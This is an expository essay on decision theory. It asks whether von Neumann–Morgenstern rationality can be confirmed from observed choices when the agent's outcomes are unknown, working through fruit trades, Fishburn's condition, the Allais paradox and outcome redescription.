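# Can von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality be verified from observed choices when the agent's outcomes are unknown?

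## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) rationality is a standard of consistency for preferences among risky prospects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in their 1944 book on game theory, and it remains the core of orthodox decision theory. An agent may want anything, as long as its preferences satisfy four consistency conditions, known as the vNM axioms. If they do, we can give each possible outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

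The claim at issue is that an observer who does not know which outcomes an agent's utility function covers cannot verify from the agent's actions that the agent is von Neumann–Morgenstern rational. The axioms apply to preferences over outcomes, so the observer has to describe the agent's choices in terms of outcomes before comparing them with the axioms. If he sees someone trade one fruit for another, for example, he has to decide what to record as the outcome.

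### A case with fruit

Beatriz buys three oranges and three bunches of grapes. Callisto offers her three more bunches of grapes for the oranges, and she gladly agrees. She then gives Deion three bunches of grapes for three oranges. Alphonso, who sees both trades, tells her she is being irrational because her preference between oranges and grapes keeps reversing, and a malicious trader could exploit this to take all her money. Beatriz answers that she wants fruit that will keep for more than seven days. The oranges she gave Callisto and the grapes she gave Deion would have spoiled before then, but everything she got in return will last.

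| | Described by kind | Described by kind and freshness |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 oranges, 3 bunches of grapes | 3 oranges and 3 bunches of grapes, all soon to spoil |
| After the trade with Callisto | 6 bunches of grapes | 3 bunches that will keep, 3 soon to spoil |
| After the trade with Deion | 3 oranges, 3 bunches of grapes | 3 oranges and 3 bunches of grapes, all of which will keep |

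In the left-hand column, she ends with the basket she started with. If each trade shows that she strictly preferred the new basket to the old one, a utility function u over baskets described by kind would have to satisfy u(3 oranges, 3 bunches) < u(0 oranges, 6 bunches) < u(3 oranges, 3 bunches), which is impossible. The right-hand column fits a utility function that counts 1 for each item that will keep and 0 for each that will not, which gives her successive baskets values of 0, 3 and 6.

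Alphonso need not be wrong about any physical fact, and he may even have noticed that some of the fruit was past its best. He and Beatriz differ over individuation, the decision about which results count as the same outcome and which count as different ones. Alphonso is the analyst, the observer who records the choices and describes them using outcomes he has chosen. His descriptions don't match Beatriz's outcome domain, which is the set of outcomes over which her preferences and utility function are defined.

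Beatriz's ontology, as the word is used here, is just her way of dividing the world into outcomes. Her utility function ranks those outcomes. A shopper who wanted overripe fruit for jam could divide the market stall into the same outcomes as Beatriz but rank them in the opposite order. Alphonso was wrong about Beatriz's ontology, since no ranking of baskets by kind alone would have made sense of her trades.

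The two notions are connected in one way. If Beatriz does not mind whether a lasting piece of fruit is an orange or a bunch of grapes, her utility function gives both the same number, and an analyst can list them separately or together without misdescribing her preferences. Merging outcomes misdescribes her preferences when she gives those outcomes different numbers.

### Lotteries, the axioms and the theorem

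Beatriz's trades involve no risk, but the vNM axioms are mostly about risk. The axioms apply to lotteries. Let X be the outcome domain, assumed finite for simplicity. A lottery L assigns each outcome x in X a probability L(x), and these probabilities sum to one. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* writes a lottery as the list of these probabilities, (p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)). A sure thing, such as a basket of fruit in the hand, is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Lotteries can be mixed. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise.

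Preference is a relation between lotteries. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M. Strict preference, L ≻ M, means that L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not; indifference, L ∼ M, means that both hold. The axioms are then conditions on ≽, for all lotteries L, M and N over X:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up in an order. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
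- Continuity: whatever lies between a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. If L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is a p between 0 and 1, inclusive, such that pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M.
- Independence: adding the same chance of the same alternative to both sides makes no difference to the comparison. For any p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

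Continuity can look absurd when one outcome is terrible. Many people think that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, at some tiny risk of being hit by a car.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the independence axiom. In 1995 Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, traced its first published statements to papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. (The "if and only if" form above is the stronger one, which Herman Rubin had used in a working paper the year before.) The axiom's absence from the 1944 book caused a good deal of confusion until Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 how von Neumann and Morgenstern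 had assumed it implicitly. They had applied the mixing operation to whole classes of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, not to single lotteries. Mixing classes requires that swapping a lottery for another in its class leaves the result in the same class as before, which is a version of independence. They had therefore assumed this condition by treating certain things as the same before they discussed any axiom. Alphonso's way of describing fruit also settles something in advance, but it produces a violation instead of hiding a condition.

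Some presentations, such as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, add a fifth condition called "reduction". It requires an agent to be indifferent between a gamble in several stages and a one-stage gamble that gives the same rewards with the same probabilities. The definition of a lottery above already includes this condition, because it records only the final probabilities. This is another decision about which options count as the same, and an agent that enjoyed the suspense of a two-stage draw would not accept it.

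Now the theorem. A utility function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome in X, represents the agent's preferences when, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where each sum runs over the outcomes in X. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is that such a function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the axioms. Both directions matter. As *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses, an agent whose preferences fail even one of the four axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

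The utility function is unique up to a positive affine change. If u represents the preferences, so does v = a·u + b for any constants a > 0 and b, and no other function does. Every such v works because probabilities sum to one, so the expected value of v for any lottery is a times the expected value of u, plus b, which leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. On both scales, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit are conventional, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

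The theorem takes the outcome set X as given. The axioms apply to lotteries on X, and the function u has X as its domain, but the theorem doesn't specify where X comes from. It seems to follow that "rational" in the vNM sense strictly describes preferences together with an outcome domain, and that calling preferences irrational without a domain in mind is an incomplete claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this qualification in passing when it discusses the Allais paradox, the best-known conflict with independence, and calls the violation definite "given how the options have been described".

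The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that a theorist can take utilities as basic and derive what the agent ought to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them. The second approach treats utility as a summary of preferences rather than something real in the agent, so the analyst doesn't have to look for it there. This doesn't help Alphonso much, because he still has to say what things the preferences are between.

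### What a choice reveals

Observers usually infer preference from behaviour by assuming that an agent that takes L when it could have taken M reveals a preference for L. In what economists call revealed preference theory, a preference is just a choice or a disposition to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, because the agent must choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead hold that a preference is a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, completeness is a substantive and disputed requirement, because an agent might have no settled judgement between two very different goods.

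Either way, choices do not always reveal preferences, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists several reasons that have nothing to do with individuation. An agent who takes L may be indifferent and have picked at random. She may also be wrong about what is on offer. Someone who takes an apple over a banana that she falsely believes is made of wax has not shown that she prefers apples to real bananas. The offer itself can also change her beliefs. Measuring utilities by von Neumann's method might require knowing how an agent compares peace in Syria with a lottery that gives a 1/4 chance of peace in Syria and a 3/4 chance of being able to play the piano. Anyone who really faced that choice would have learned something surprising about the world, so her answer would reflect her new beliefs rather than her current ones.

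The wax banana case is the easiest of these to confuse with Beatriz's. The chooser in that case has a false belief about the option, and correcting it might change her choice. Beatriz has no false beliefs, and telling her more about the fruit would not change her choice.

So suppose, in Alphonso's favour, that Beatriz knows exactly what each trader is offering and adds a penny to each swap. If she would rather keep a penny than lose it, indifference between the baskets no longer explains her behaviour. If we describe the fruit only by kind, she ends up with what she started with and is two pennies poorer, much like the job candidate in *Money-Pump Arguments* who trades contracts with a dean until he holds his first offer again and has lost $60. If we also take freshness into account, she has spent two pennies on six items of better fruit. The disagreement therefore remains even when her choices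 are as clear as possible.

### Proving a violation and proving compliance

The claim that nobody can "verify" an agent's rationality from its choices may mean either that choices cannot prove the agent breaks the axioms or that they cannot prove it obeys them. The two proofs fail for different reasons, and only the first failure depends entirely on not knowing the outcomes.

If Alphonso knew that Beatriz's outcome domain divided fruit only by kind, then her two penny-paying swaps, made with no change of taste in between, would prove a violation. No later choices could undo that proof, because no utility function on that domain fits both swaps. Without that knowledge, the swaps show only that either her preferences are inconsistent or Alphonso has merged outcomes that she distinguishes. Similarly, a scientific hypothesis often has observable consequences only when combined with other assumptions,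 so a failed prediction does not show whether to give up the hypothesis or one of those assumptions. Here the extra assumption is a list of outcomes. How much this protects an agent from being found irrational depends on which lists the analyst must take seriously. If any description is allowed, then every choice record, meaning a finite list of observed choices of one lottery over another, is consistent with rationality under some list of outcomes. Beatriz's appeal to freshness is more plausible than that, since many shoppers care how long fruit will keep.

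Even an analyst who knows the outcome domain perfectly cannot verify from observed choices that an agent complies with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. With only two outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability from 0 to 1, and the axioms cover all of them, while a choice record is finite. Real agents never face most of the choices to which the theory appeals. Continuity is especially hard to check because it asserts that there is a point of exact indifference, and a plain choice does not distinguish indifference from a slight preference. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes testing language models against the axioms. It says that because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, checking them exhausts what the standard of rationality implies "for the elicited data", which leaves out any choices that were not elicited.

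An analyst who knows the outcomes can at least report that the agent has shown no inconsistency so far. An analyst who doesn't know them can't reliably report even that. Suppose Beatriz invented the story about freshness, and she really does divide fruit by kind, and her preference between the two baskets flipped and flipped back for no reason. Suppose too that no pennies changed hands, and that an analyst less attentive than Alphonso recorded only how many pieces of fruit she was carrying. He wrote down six all three times, so each trade appears to exchange an outcome for itself and he finds no inconsistency.

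## How choices test expected utility when the outcomes are known

Suppose the analyst has a finite list of outcomes that exactly matches the agent's outcome domain, and the analyst and the agent both know the probabilities in every lottery on offer. The analyst wants to know whether a choice record is EU-consistent, meaning that some utility function gives every chosen lottery a strictly higher expected utility than the rejected one. The analyst can't try every utility function, because there are infinitely many, but the formula for expected utility is simple enough that a finite calculation can answer the question.

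### Choices as vectors

Put the m outcomes in a fixed order. A lottery p is then a list of m probabilities, and a utility function u is a list of m numbers. (Here p and q stand for whole lotteries, whereas p in the axioms above was a single probability.) The expected utility of p is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up, written u·p. If the agent chose p over q, then u fits that choice when u·p > u·q, or equivalently when

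u·(p − q) > 0.

So the analyst can discard the two lotteries and keep only the vector p − q. Each entry is the change in an outcome's probability when the agent chooses p instead of q. The entries sum to zero because any probability taken from one outcome goes to others.

For example, if Beatriz's outcomes really were baskets described by kind, with the mixed basket listed first and the six bunches of grapes second, her first trade would be the vector (−1, 1) and her second (1, −1). No utility function u fits both trades. The vectors add up to zero, so their products with u also add up to zero and can't both be positive.

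### Fishburn's condition

Peter Fishburn turned this observation into a complete test in *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975). Let d₁, …, dₙ be the vectors for the n recorded choices, each equal to the chosen lottery minus the rejected one. The record is EU-consistent if and only if no weighted average of these vectors is zero, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

Half of the proof repeats the argument about Beatriz. Suppose that w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ = 0 for some such weights, and that u fits every choice. Taking the dot product with u gives w₁(u·d₁) + … + wₙ(u·dₙ) = 0. Every u·dᵢ is positive and at least one weight is positive, so the left-hand side is positive, a contradiction.

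For the other half, suppose that no weighted average of the vectors is zero. The weighted averages form a region that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let c be the point of the region closest to zero. By assumption, c is not zero. For any dᵢ, the segment from c to dᵢ stays inside the region. If c·dᵢ were smaller than c·c, points on the segment near c would be closer to zero than c is, contradicting the choice of c. So c·dᵢ ≥ c·c > 0 for every choice, and c is a utility function that fits the whole record. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) reaches the same conclusion through Gordan's lemma, a standard theorem about when a plane can separate a set of vectors from zero.

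The utility function c is an average of the shifts in probability that the agent's choices made, so an outcome gets a high utility if the agent tended to move probability onto it.

When choices fail the test because a weighted average of the vectors is zero, mixing the chosen lotteries in proportion to the weights gives exactly the same lottery as mixing the rejected ones. The agent would have faced the same overall odds if it had made the opposite choice every time.

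The analyst can check the condition with a linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the n weights. One equation for each outcome makes the average zero in that entry, and one more makes the weights sum to one. Alternatively, the analyst can solve for the utilities directly, keeping them between −1 and 1, requiring u·dᵢ ≥ t for every choice, and making t as large as possible. The record is EU-consistent if the largest t is above zero. Standard algorithms solve either version in polynomial time.

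The calculation is this easy because each observation compares just two lotteries. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, contrast this with experiments in which people divide a budget between two assets. In those experiments, a person making a single choice picks one option over infinitely many others, so an analyst needs a further theorem to reduce the problem to finitely many inequalities.

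### The Allais pair

The best-known record that fails the test contains only two choices and comes from a paradox Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, the agent first chooses between 100 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. It then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second.

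| | 0 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen first: 100 for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected: the three-way gamble | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| **Difference** | **−0.01** | **0.11** | **−0.10** |
| Chosen second: 10% chance of 500 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rejected: 11% chance of 100 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Difference** | **0.01** | **−0.11** | **0.10** |

The two difference vectors sum to zero, so their equally weighted average is also zero and Fishburn's condition fails. The same contradiction appears if we write out the inequalities. The first choice requires 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100). No utilities satisfy both, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

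Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two problems the agent will face. If it makes the usual choices, its overall odds are 5% for 500, 50% for 100 and 45% for nothing. If it makes the opposite choice in both problems, the odds are 5%, 50% and 45% again. An agent that strictly preferred its own choice both times would have to count the first set of odds as better than the second, although they are the same lottery. (Some defenders of the usual choices describe the prizes differently, but here the analyst knows that the outcomes are just the three sums of money.)

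### Why checking the axioms one by one is not enough

Lim and Strzalecki point out that checking the record against each vNM axiom in turn can miss a violation completely. Their main example is the Allais pair. The agent made a choice both times, so there is no violation of completeness. Transitivity applies only to a chain of comparisons, and no lottery appears in both problems. Continuity concerns a point of indifference, which the two choices don't test for.

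Independence doesn't apply either. Mixing both lotteries of a pair with the same third lottery always shrinks the difference between them. If each original lottery makes up 25% of its mixture, for example, the new difference vector is a quarter of the old one. In the Allais pair, the difference vectors have the same length, so neither pair of lotteries can be produced by mixing the other with a third lottery. The record therefore satisfies independence only because it contains no choices to which the axiom applies.

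The conflict appears only when we add an unrecorded comparison between 100 for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. If we give each option an 11% chance and pay 100 otherwise, we get the first Allais problem. If we pay nothing otherwise, we get the second. By completeness, the agent must find one option in the unrecorded pair at least as good as the other. If that option is the certain 100, independence requires the agent to find an 11% chance of 100 at least as good as a 10% chance of 500, but it strictly preferred the chance of 500. If that option is the gamble, independence requires the agent to find the three-way gamble at least as good as 100 for certain, but it strictly preferred the certain 100. The usual choices therefore cannot belong to a full set of preferences that satisfies the axioms.

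The Allais pair conflicts with what the axioms jointly imply, although it does not directly violate any single axiom. A program that checked each axiom separately against the two recorded choices would find no violation. To detect the conflict, it would also have to search through what the axioms imply about lotteries that nobody offered, and there is a continuum of those.

Lim and Strzalecki's remedy is an axiom with more of these consequences already built in. They call it strong independence:

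If the agent prefers p₁ to q₁, and p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some λ > 0, then it prefers p₂ to q₂.

In other words, if two choices involve shifts of probability in the same direction, the agent must accept both shifts or reject both, whatever their sizes and whatever else the lotteries contain. Any expected-utility maximiser obeys this, because u·(p₂ − q₂) is λ times u·(p₁ − q₁) and so has the same sign. In the Allais pair, λ is 1, because moving from the three-way gamble to 100 for certain is the same shift as moving from a 10% chance of 500 to an 11% chance of 100. An agent that makes the first move should therefore make the second.

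Comparing choices two at a time still isn't enough for longer records. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A produces the vectors (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). No two of these are parallel, so strong independence has nothing to say, but the three sum to zero. Transitivity would catch this particular cycle. To catch every such case, Lim and Strzalecki extend their axiom to k choices. If the agent prefers p₁ to q₁, and so on up to pₖ₋₁ to qₖ₋₁, and if

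pₖ − qₖ = λ₁(p₁ − q₁) + … + λₖ₋₁(pₖ₋₁ − qₖ₋₁), with no λ below zero,

then it must prefer pₖ to qₖ. They prove that a record of n choices satisfies the version for n choices if and only if it is EU-consistent. If there are fewer outcomes than choices, it is enough to check the version for m choices, where m is the number of outcomes. With three prizes, then, a record of a thousand choices that fails the test must contain three or fewer choices that already conflict among themselves.

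The extended axiom is easier to interpret than Fishburn's condition but much slower to check. For n choices, the analyst would have to consider every order of the choices, with either lottery of each pair listed first, which makes 2ⁿ·n! arrangements. Ten choices have about 3.7 billion arrangements, while the linear program has ten unknown weights.

*The Empirical Content of Expected Utility* (Mononen, 2025) shows that the observable content of expected utility theory lies in completeness, transitivity and a strong form of independence. Continuity adds something testable only when independence takes one of its common weaker forms.

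### Violations and mistakes

Real agents sometimes make mistakes, so their choices can fail the test even when they have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Experimental economists often model these mistakes by adding a random error to each lottery's expected utility, drawn anew from the same distribution for every choice. The agent then picks the lottery with the higher total. This is usually the better lottery, and mistakes are more common when the two lotteries have similar expected utilities.

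In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people chose between an 80% chance of winning 4 and a certain 3, and then between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. The second problem has the same prizes, with each chance of winning divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser should choose the gamble on 4 in both problems or in neither. But 20% of people chose it in the first problem and 65% in the second. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect.

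Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, but it does not shrink the errors. Under the usual "logit" model of errors, someone who picks the worse option one time in six in the first problem will pick it about two times in five in the second. That person would still pick the better option more often than not in both problems, but the majority choice in a group can change. Suppose that 35 people in every 100 like the 4-gamble so much that they always take it, while the other 65 mildly prefer the 3 and err at the rates just given. The share that takes the 4-gamble then rises from about 46% to 61%, so the majority choice changes even though each person's utility function stays fixed.

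Lim and Strzalecki avoid the problem by making the two shifts of probability the same size. They keep the certain 3 and replace the 80% chance of 4 with a new gamble:

| | 0 | 3 | 4 | Expected gain over the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original first problem: 80% chance of 4, minus a certain 3 | 0.20 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Modified first problem: 20% chance of 4 and 75% chance of 3, minus a certain 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
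| Second problem: 20% chance of 4, minus 25% chance of 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last column assumes for illustration that utility equals money. The vectors in the bottom two rows are identical, so the two rows have the same difference in expected utility under every utility function. Random errors of this kind will therefore reverse both choices equally often. If the two shares still differ in a large enough sample, neither these errors nor differences in taste between people can explain the difference.

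The Allais pair already has this property, since its two vectors have the same length. Suppose an agent with a fixed utility function takes the safer side with probability s in each problem, independently. It will show the usual Allais pattern with probability s(1 − s), which can be as high as one quarter, so a single pair of Allais choices from an agent whose choices vary like this proves very little. But the agent will be equally likely to show the reverse pattern, choosing the gamble in the first problem and the 11% chance of 100 in the second. If one pattern is much more common than the other, errors of this kind don't explain the difference.

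This protection relies on errors being no larger for some lotteries than for others, but people may well find a three-way gamble harder to judge than a guaranteed 3. An agent that does not maximise expected utility can also pass the test by luck. Lim and Strzalecki tried seven versions of prospect theory, a rival theory in which people weight probabilities unevenly, and all seven failed their test. Versions with a few special parameter values would pass, but repeating the test with slightly different lotteries should detect those too.

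### What a pass shows

Suppose that another agent takes 100 for certain in the first Allais problem and the 11% chance of 100 in the second. Both choices have the vector (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10), and no average of the two is zero, so the record passes the test. The utility function from the proof of Fishburn's condition is that vector itself. It gives nothing a utility of −0.01, 100 a utility of 0.11 and 500 a utility of −0.10, so it fits both choices while ranking 500 below nothing. Utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05 fit just as well. If the agent could have either 100 or 500 for certain, he would take 100 under the first function and 500 under the second. The record gives the analyst no reason to favour either function, though he may be confident on other grounds that people like money.

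Even if the observer assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, he can deduce a new choice from the record only when its vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of the vectors he already has. In every other comparison, the agent could choose either option.

If the agent has a utility function, more data would help the analyst find it. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives a method whose estimates approach the agent's true preference as the analyst observes more choices between random lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. The method works even if the lotteries all come from a small region of the full range. But the result assumes that the agent has expected-utility preferences, which is what the analyst wanted to check.

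Without that assumption, preferences that fit every recorded choice can still differ greatly from the agent's own. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) describes an agent who always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 1. The experimenter offers only pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. However many pairs she has offered, some preference fits every choice so far and still ranks 0 above 1. The paper also proves that, for any continuous preference over a range like this one, the fitted preferences can drift towards complete indifference as the data grow. The experimenter can rule this out by assuming that the agent prefers more to less, but she has not observed that.

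All of this treats a choice of p over q as a strict preference. If the choice shows only that the agent found p at least as good as q, the condition on utility becomes u·(p − q) ≥ 0. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number satisfies this condition for any record of choices, because an agent indifferent between all outcomes may choose anything, so no record can fail the test.

Requiring more money to have higher utility, as Polisson and colleagues do, rules out the constant utility function, but the usual Allais choices still don't contradict expected utility. If 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 10 and 11, both options in the first problem have an expected utility of exactly 10, and both in the second have 1.1. The usual choices could then come from an agent that was indifferent in both problems and picked at random.

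As with Beatriz, the analyst can rule out indifference by taking a penny off the chosen option's payoff. Suppose the agent still takes the safe option when it pays only 99.99, and still takes the 10% chance when the prize is only 499.99. If the agent always prefers more money, it must have had a strict preference both times. This restores the contradiction, but the analyst has to add two outcomes to the list.

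Finally, passing the test is no evidence of expected utility if no set of answers could have failed it. Some experimenters draw their lotteries at random to avoid biasing the results. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes come from a continuous range, the record will be EU-consistent with probability one, whatever the subjects choose. Two choices can conflict only if they have some outcomes in common, and with probability one no prize turns up twice, so the analyst can give a utility of 1 to every prize in a chosen lottery and 0 to every prize in a rejected one. Lim and Strzalecki found no violations in choices13k, a large dataset whose lotteries were drawn in roughly this way.

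## Why every record of choices passes when outcomes may be described freely

If the analyst doesn't know the agent's outcome domain and may describe the outcomes in any way, then any record of choices between pairs of different lotteries is EU-consistent under some description. This holds for the Allais pair, and even for an agent that makes opposite choices between the same two lotteries on Monday and Tuesday.

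### Writing the occasion into the outcome

Suppose the record contains n choices, and on occasion i the agent chose lottery pᵢ over a different lottery qᵢ. We can replace each outcome z that could arise on that occasion with a tagged outcome (z, i), whose description includes the occasion. Winning 100 in the first problem and winning 100 in the second are then different outcomes. The probabilities don't change, so if pᵢ gave z a probability of 0.89, the redescribed lottery gives (z, i) a probability of 0.89. It gives outcomes with other tags zero probability.

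Now set

u(z, i) = pᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z).

The expected utility of the chosen lottery, minus that of the rejected one, is

Σ (pᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z))·u(z, i) = Σ (pᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z))²,

where each sum runs over the outcomes z. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, and the two lotteries differ somewhere, so the chosen lottery always comes out strictly ahead. The record is EU-consistent.

The proof does not depend on what the agent chose. If the agent had chosen qᵢ instead, the utilities with tag i would change sign and the sum of squares would stay the same.

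For the Allais pair, the formula gives these utilities:

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 500 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first problem, the certain 100 has an expected utility of 0.11 and the three-way gamble has 0.0878. In the second, the 10% chance of 500 has 0.019 and the 11% chance of 100 has −0.0032. In both problems, the chosen option's expected utility is higher by 0.0222.

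This is absurd as a theory of what anyone wants, because the first column ranks 500 below 100 and even below getting nothing. But the proof needs only one function that fits, and there are more sensible ones. For example, the utilities of getting nothing, 100 and 500 could be 0, 10 and 10.5 in the first problem, and 0, 10 and 20 in the second. The certain 100 then has a higher expected utility than the gamble, 10 against 9.95, and the chance of 500 has a higher expected utility than the chance of 100, 2 against 1.1.

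Ranking all lotteries over the tagged outcomes by expected utility gives a full set of preferences that satisfies all four vNM axioms. No later choice can contradict these preferences, because a new occasion gives the outcomes a new tag, and the analyst can pick their utilities after seeing what the agent does. For the same reason, the tagged utilities can't be used to predict later choices.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) collects several earlier warnings about redescribing outcomes to save the axioms. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that using this method to rescue them from the Allais paradox meant that "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Amos Tversky wrote that without constraints "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms", which leaves the theory empty both as a description of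 behaviour and as a standard for it. In response, philosophers have proposed limits on redescription.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that these rescues usually work by ensuring that an axiom never applies. They would prefer a redescription under which the agent's first choice and the axiom together imply the second choice. Tagging falls far short of this, because the first Allais choice restricts only the utilities with the first tag and leaves those with the second tag completely open.

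The proof depends on each occasion offering just two lotteries. Suppose a menu contains lotteries F and G and also a coin toss between them, and the agent strictly prefers the coin toss to both. The expected utility of the coin toss is halfway between those of F and G, so it can't exceed both, whatever utilities the analyst assigns to outcomes on that occasion. To fit this choice to expected utility, the analyst has to tag each outcome with the option it came from as well as the occasion, so that 100 won through the coin toss differs from 100 won through F. He can then give every outcome of the chosen option a utility of 1 and all the others 0. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) analyses an experiment with menus like this, in which people chose among mixtures of two lotteries. But it treats the chosen mixture as only weakly preferred to the rest, so an expected-utility maximiser who was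 indifferent between the two lotteries could have chosen it.

### Records in which no outcome recurs

Tagging works, and randomly drawn prizes make a useless test, for the same reason: no outcome appears in more than one choice. Each choice's difference vector then has its non-zero entries where all the other vectors have zeros, so no weighted average of them can be zero. Lim and Strzalecki assume only that the prizes come from a continuous distribution. The number of prizes in each lottery can follow any discrete distribution, and the probabilities can follow any distribution.

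Tags separate the entries in the same way. An experimenter can fix this in a random design by reusing prizes, but no design can fix it for tags, because the analyst can put a new tag on a reused prize.

In the choices13k dataset, each person answered each question five times. Someone who switched answers between repetitions would contradict expected utility if the prizes counted as the same outcomes each time. To set these switches aside, Lim and Strzalecki kept only the questions that a person answered the same way all five times in one analysis, and used the person's more frequent answer in another. An analyst who treated the same prize as a different outcome in each repetition could keep all five answers without finding a contradiction.

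When the outcomes are fixed, any long enough questionnaire can expose a violation. The entries of a difference vector sum to zero, so with m outcomes the vectors lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions. Any m of them are therefore linearly dependent, which means that they sum to zero when multiplied by some coefficients that are not all zero. An agent that chooses pᵢ wherever the coefficient is positive and qᵢ wherever it is negative will fail Fishburn's condition. For example, if the outcomes are three sums of money, any three questions have at least one set of answers that no utility function fits. This argument fails under tagging because each new question adds its own outcomes, so the number of questions never reaches the number of outcomes.

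Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, present the issue as a dispute between Alice, a theorist with an experiment to publish, and Bob, a suspicious editor. Bob worries that Alice has picked questions whose answers her theory could explain whatever they were. His only protection is to require more questions than the theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the length of the longest questionnaire that the theory can explain whatever the answers are.

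For expected utility this length is modest. Basu and Echenique find that it grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world when agents bet on events of unknown probability and care only about expected winnings. With ten states, Bob needs 11 questions. But if Alice's theory is only that people have complete and transitive preferences over numbers, no length is enough, since she can write a questionnaire of any length in which no number appears twice. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* reports the same difficulty for many common kinds of alternatives, where for any finite set of observations there is some preference that fits perfectly. An analyst who tags outcomes can create this problem after the answers are in, by describing repeated outcomes as different ones so that none appears twice.

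Economists have met a similar problem when studying consumers. *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (Varian, 1988) considers an economist who knows how much of each good a consumer bought on each occasion, and the price of every good but one. If she bought a different quantity of that good each time, any record of her other purchases is consistent with maximising utility, because the economist can suppose that the good was so expensive that spending on it far exceeded spending on everything else.

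The quantity of the extra good acts as a tag. On occasions with the same tag, purchases of the other goods must be consistent with each other, and Varian proves that utility maximisation requires nothing more. The same is true of lotteries. If outcomes are tagged by day rather than by individual choice, each day has its own utilities, so the record passes exactly when each day's choices pass on their own. The usual Allais choices pass if the agent faces the two problems on different days, and fail if it faces both on the same day.

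Varian also claimed that there is no restriction if the economist knows the extra good's price but not its quantity. *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (van Bruggen, 2016) gives a counterexample to the original proof and a new proof of the claim.

The test can detect violations again if the economist knows an upper limit on what the consumer spent on the extra good. In Varian's example, she first buys 1 unit of one good and 2 of another at prices of 1 and 2. Later the prices are 2 and 1, and she buys 2 units and 1 unit. Each time she spends 5 on a basket when she could have bought the other for 4, which looks inconsistent. Suppose she also buys 1 unit of the extra good the first time and 2 units the second. This can explain the reversal only if she spends at least 1 on the extra good the first time. If the economist knows that she spent less than that, the violation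 is real.

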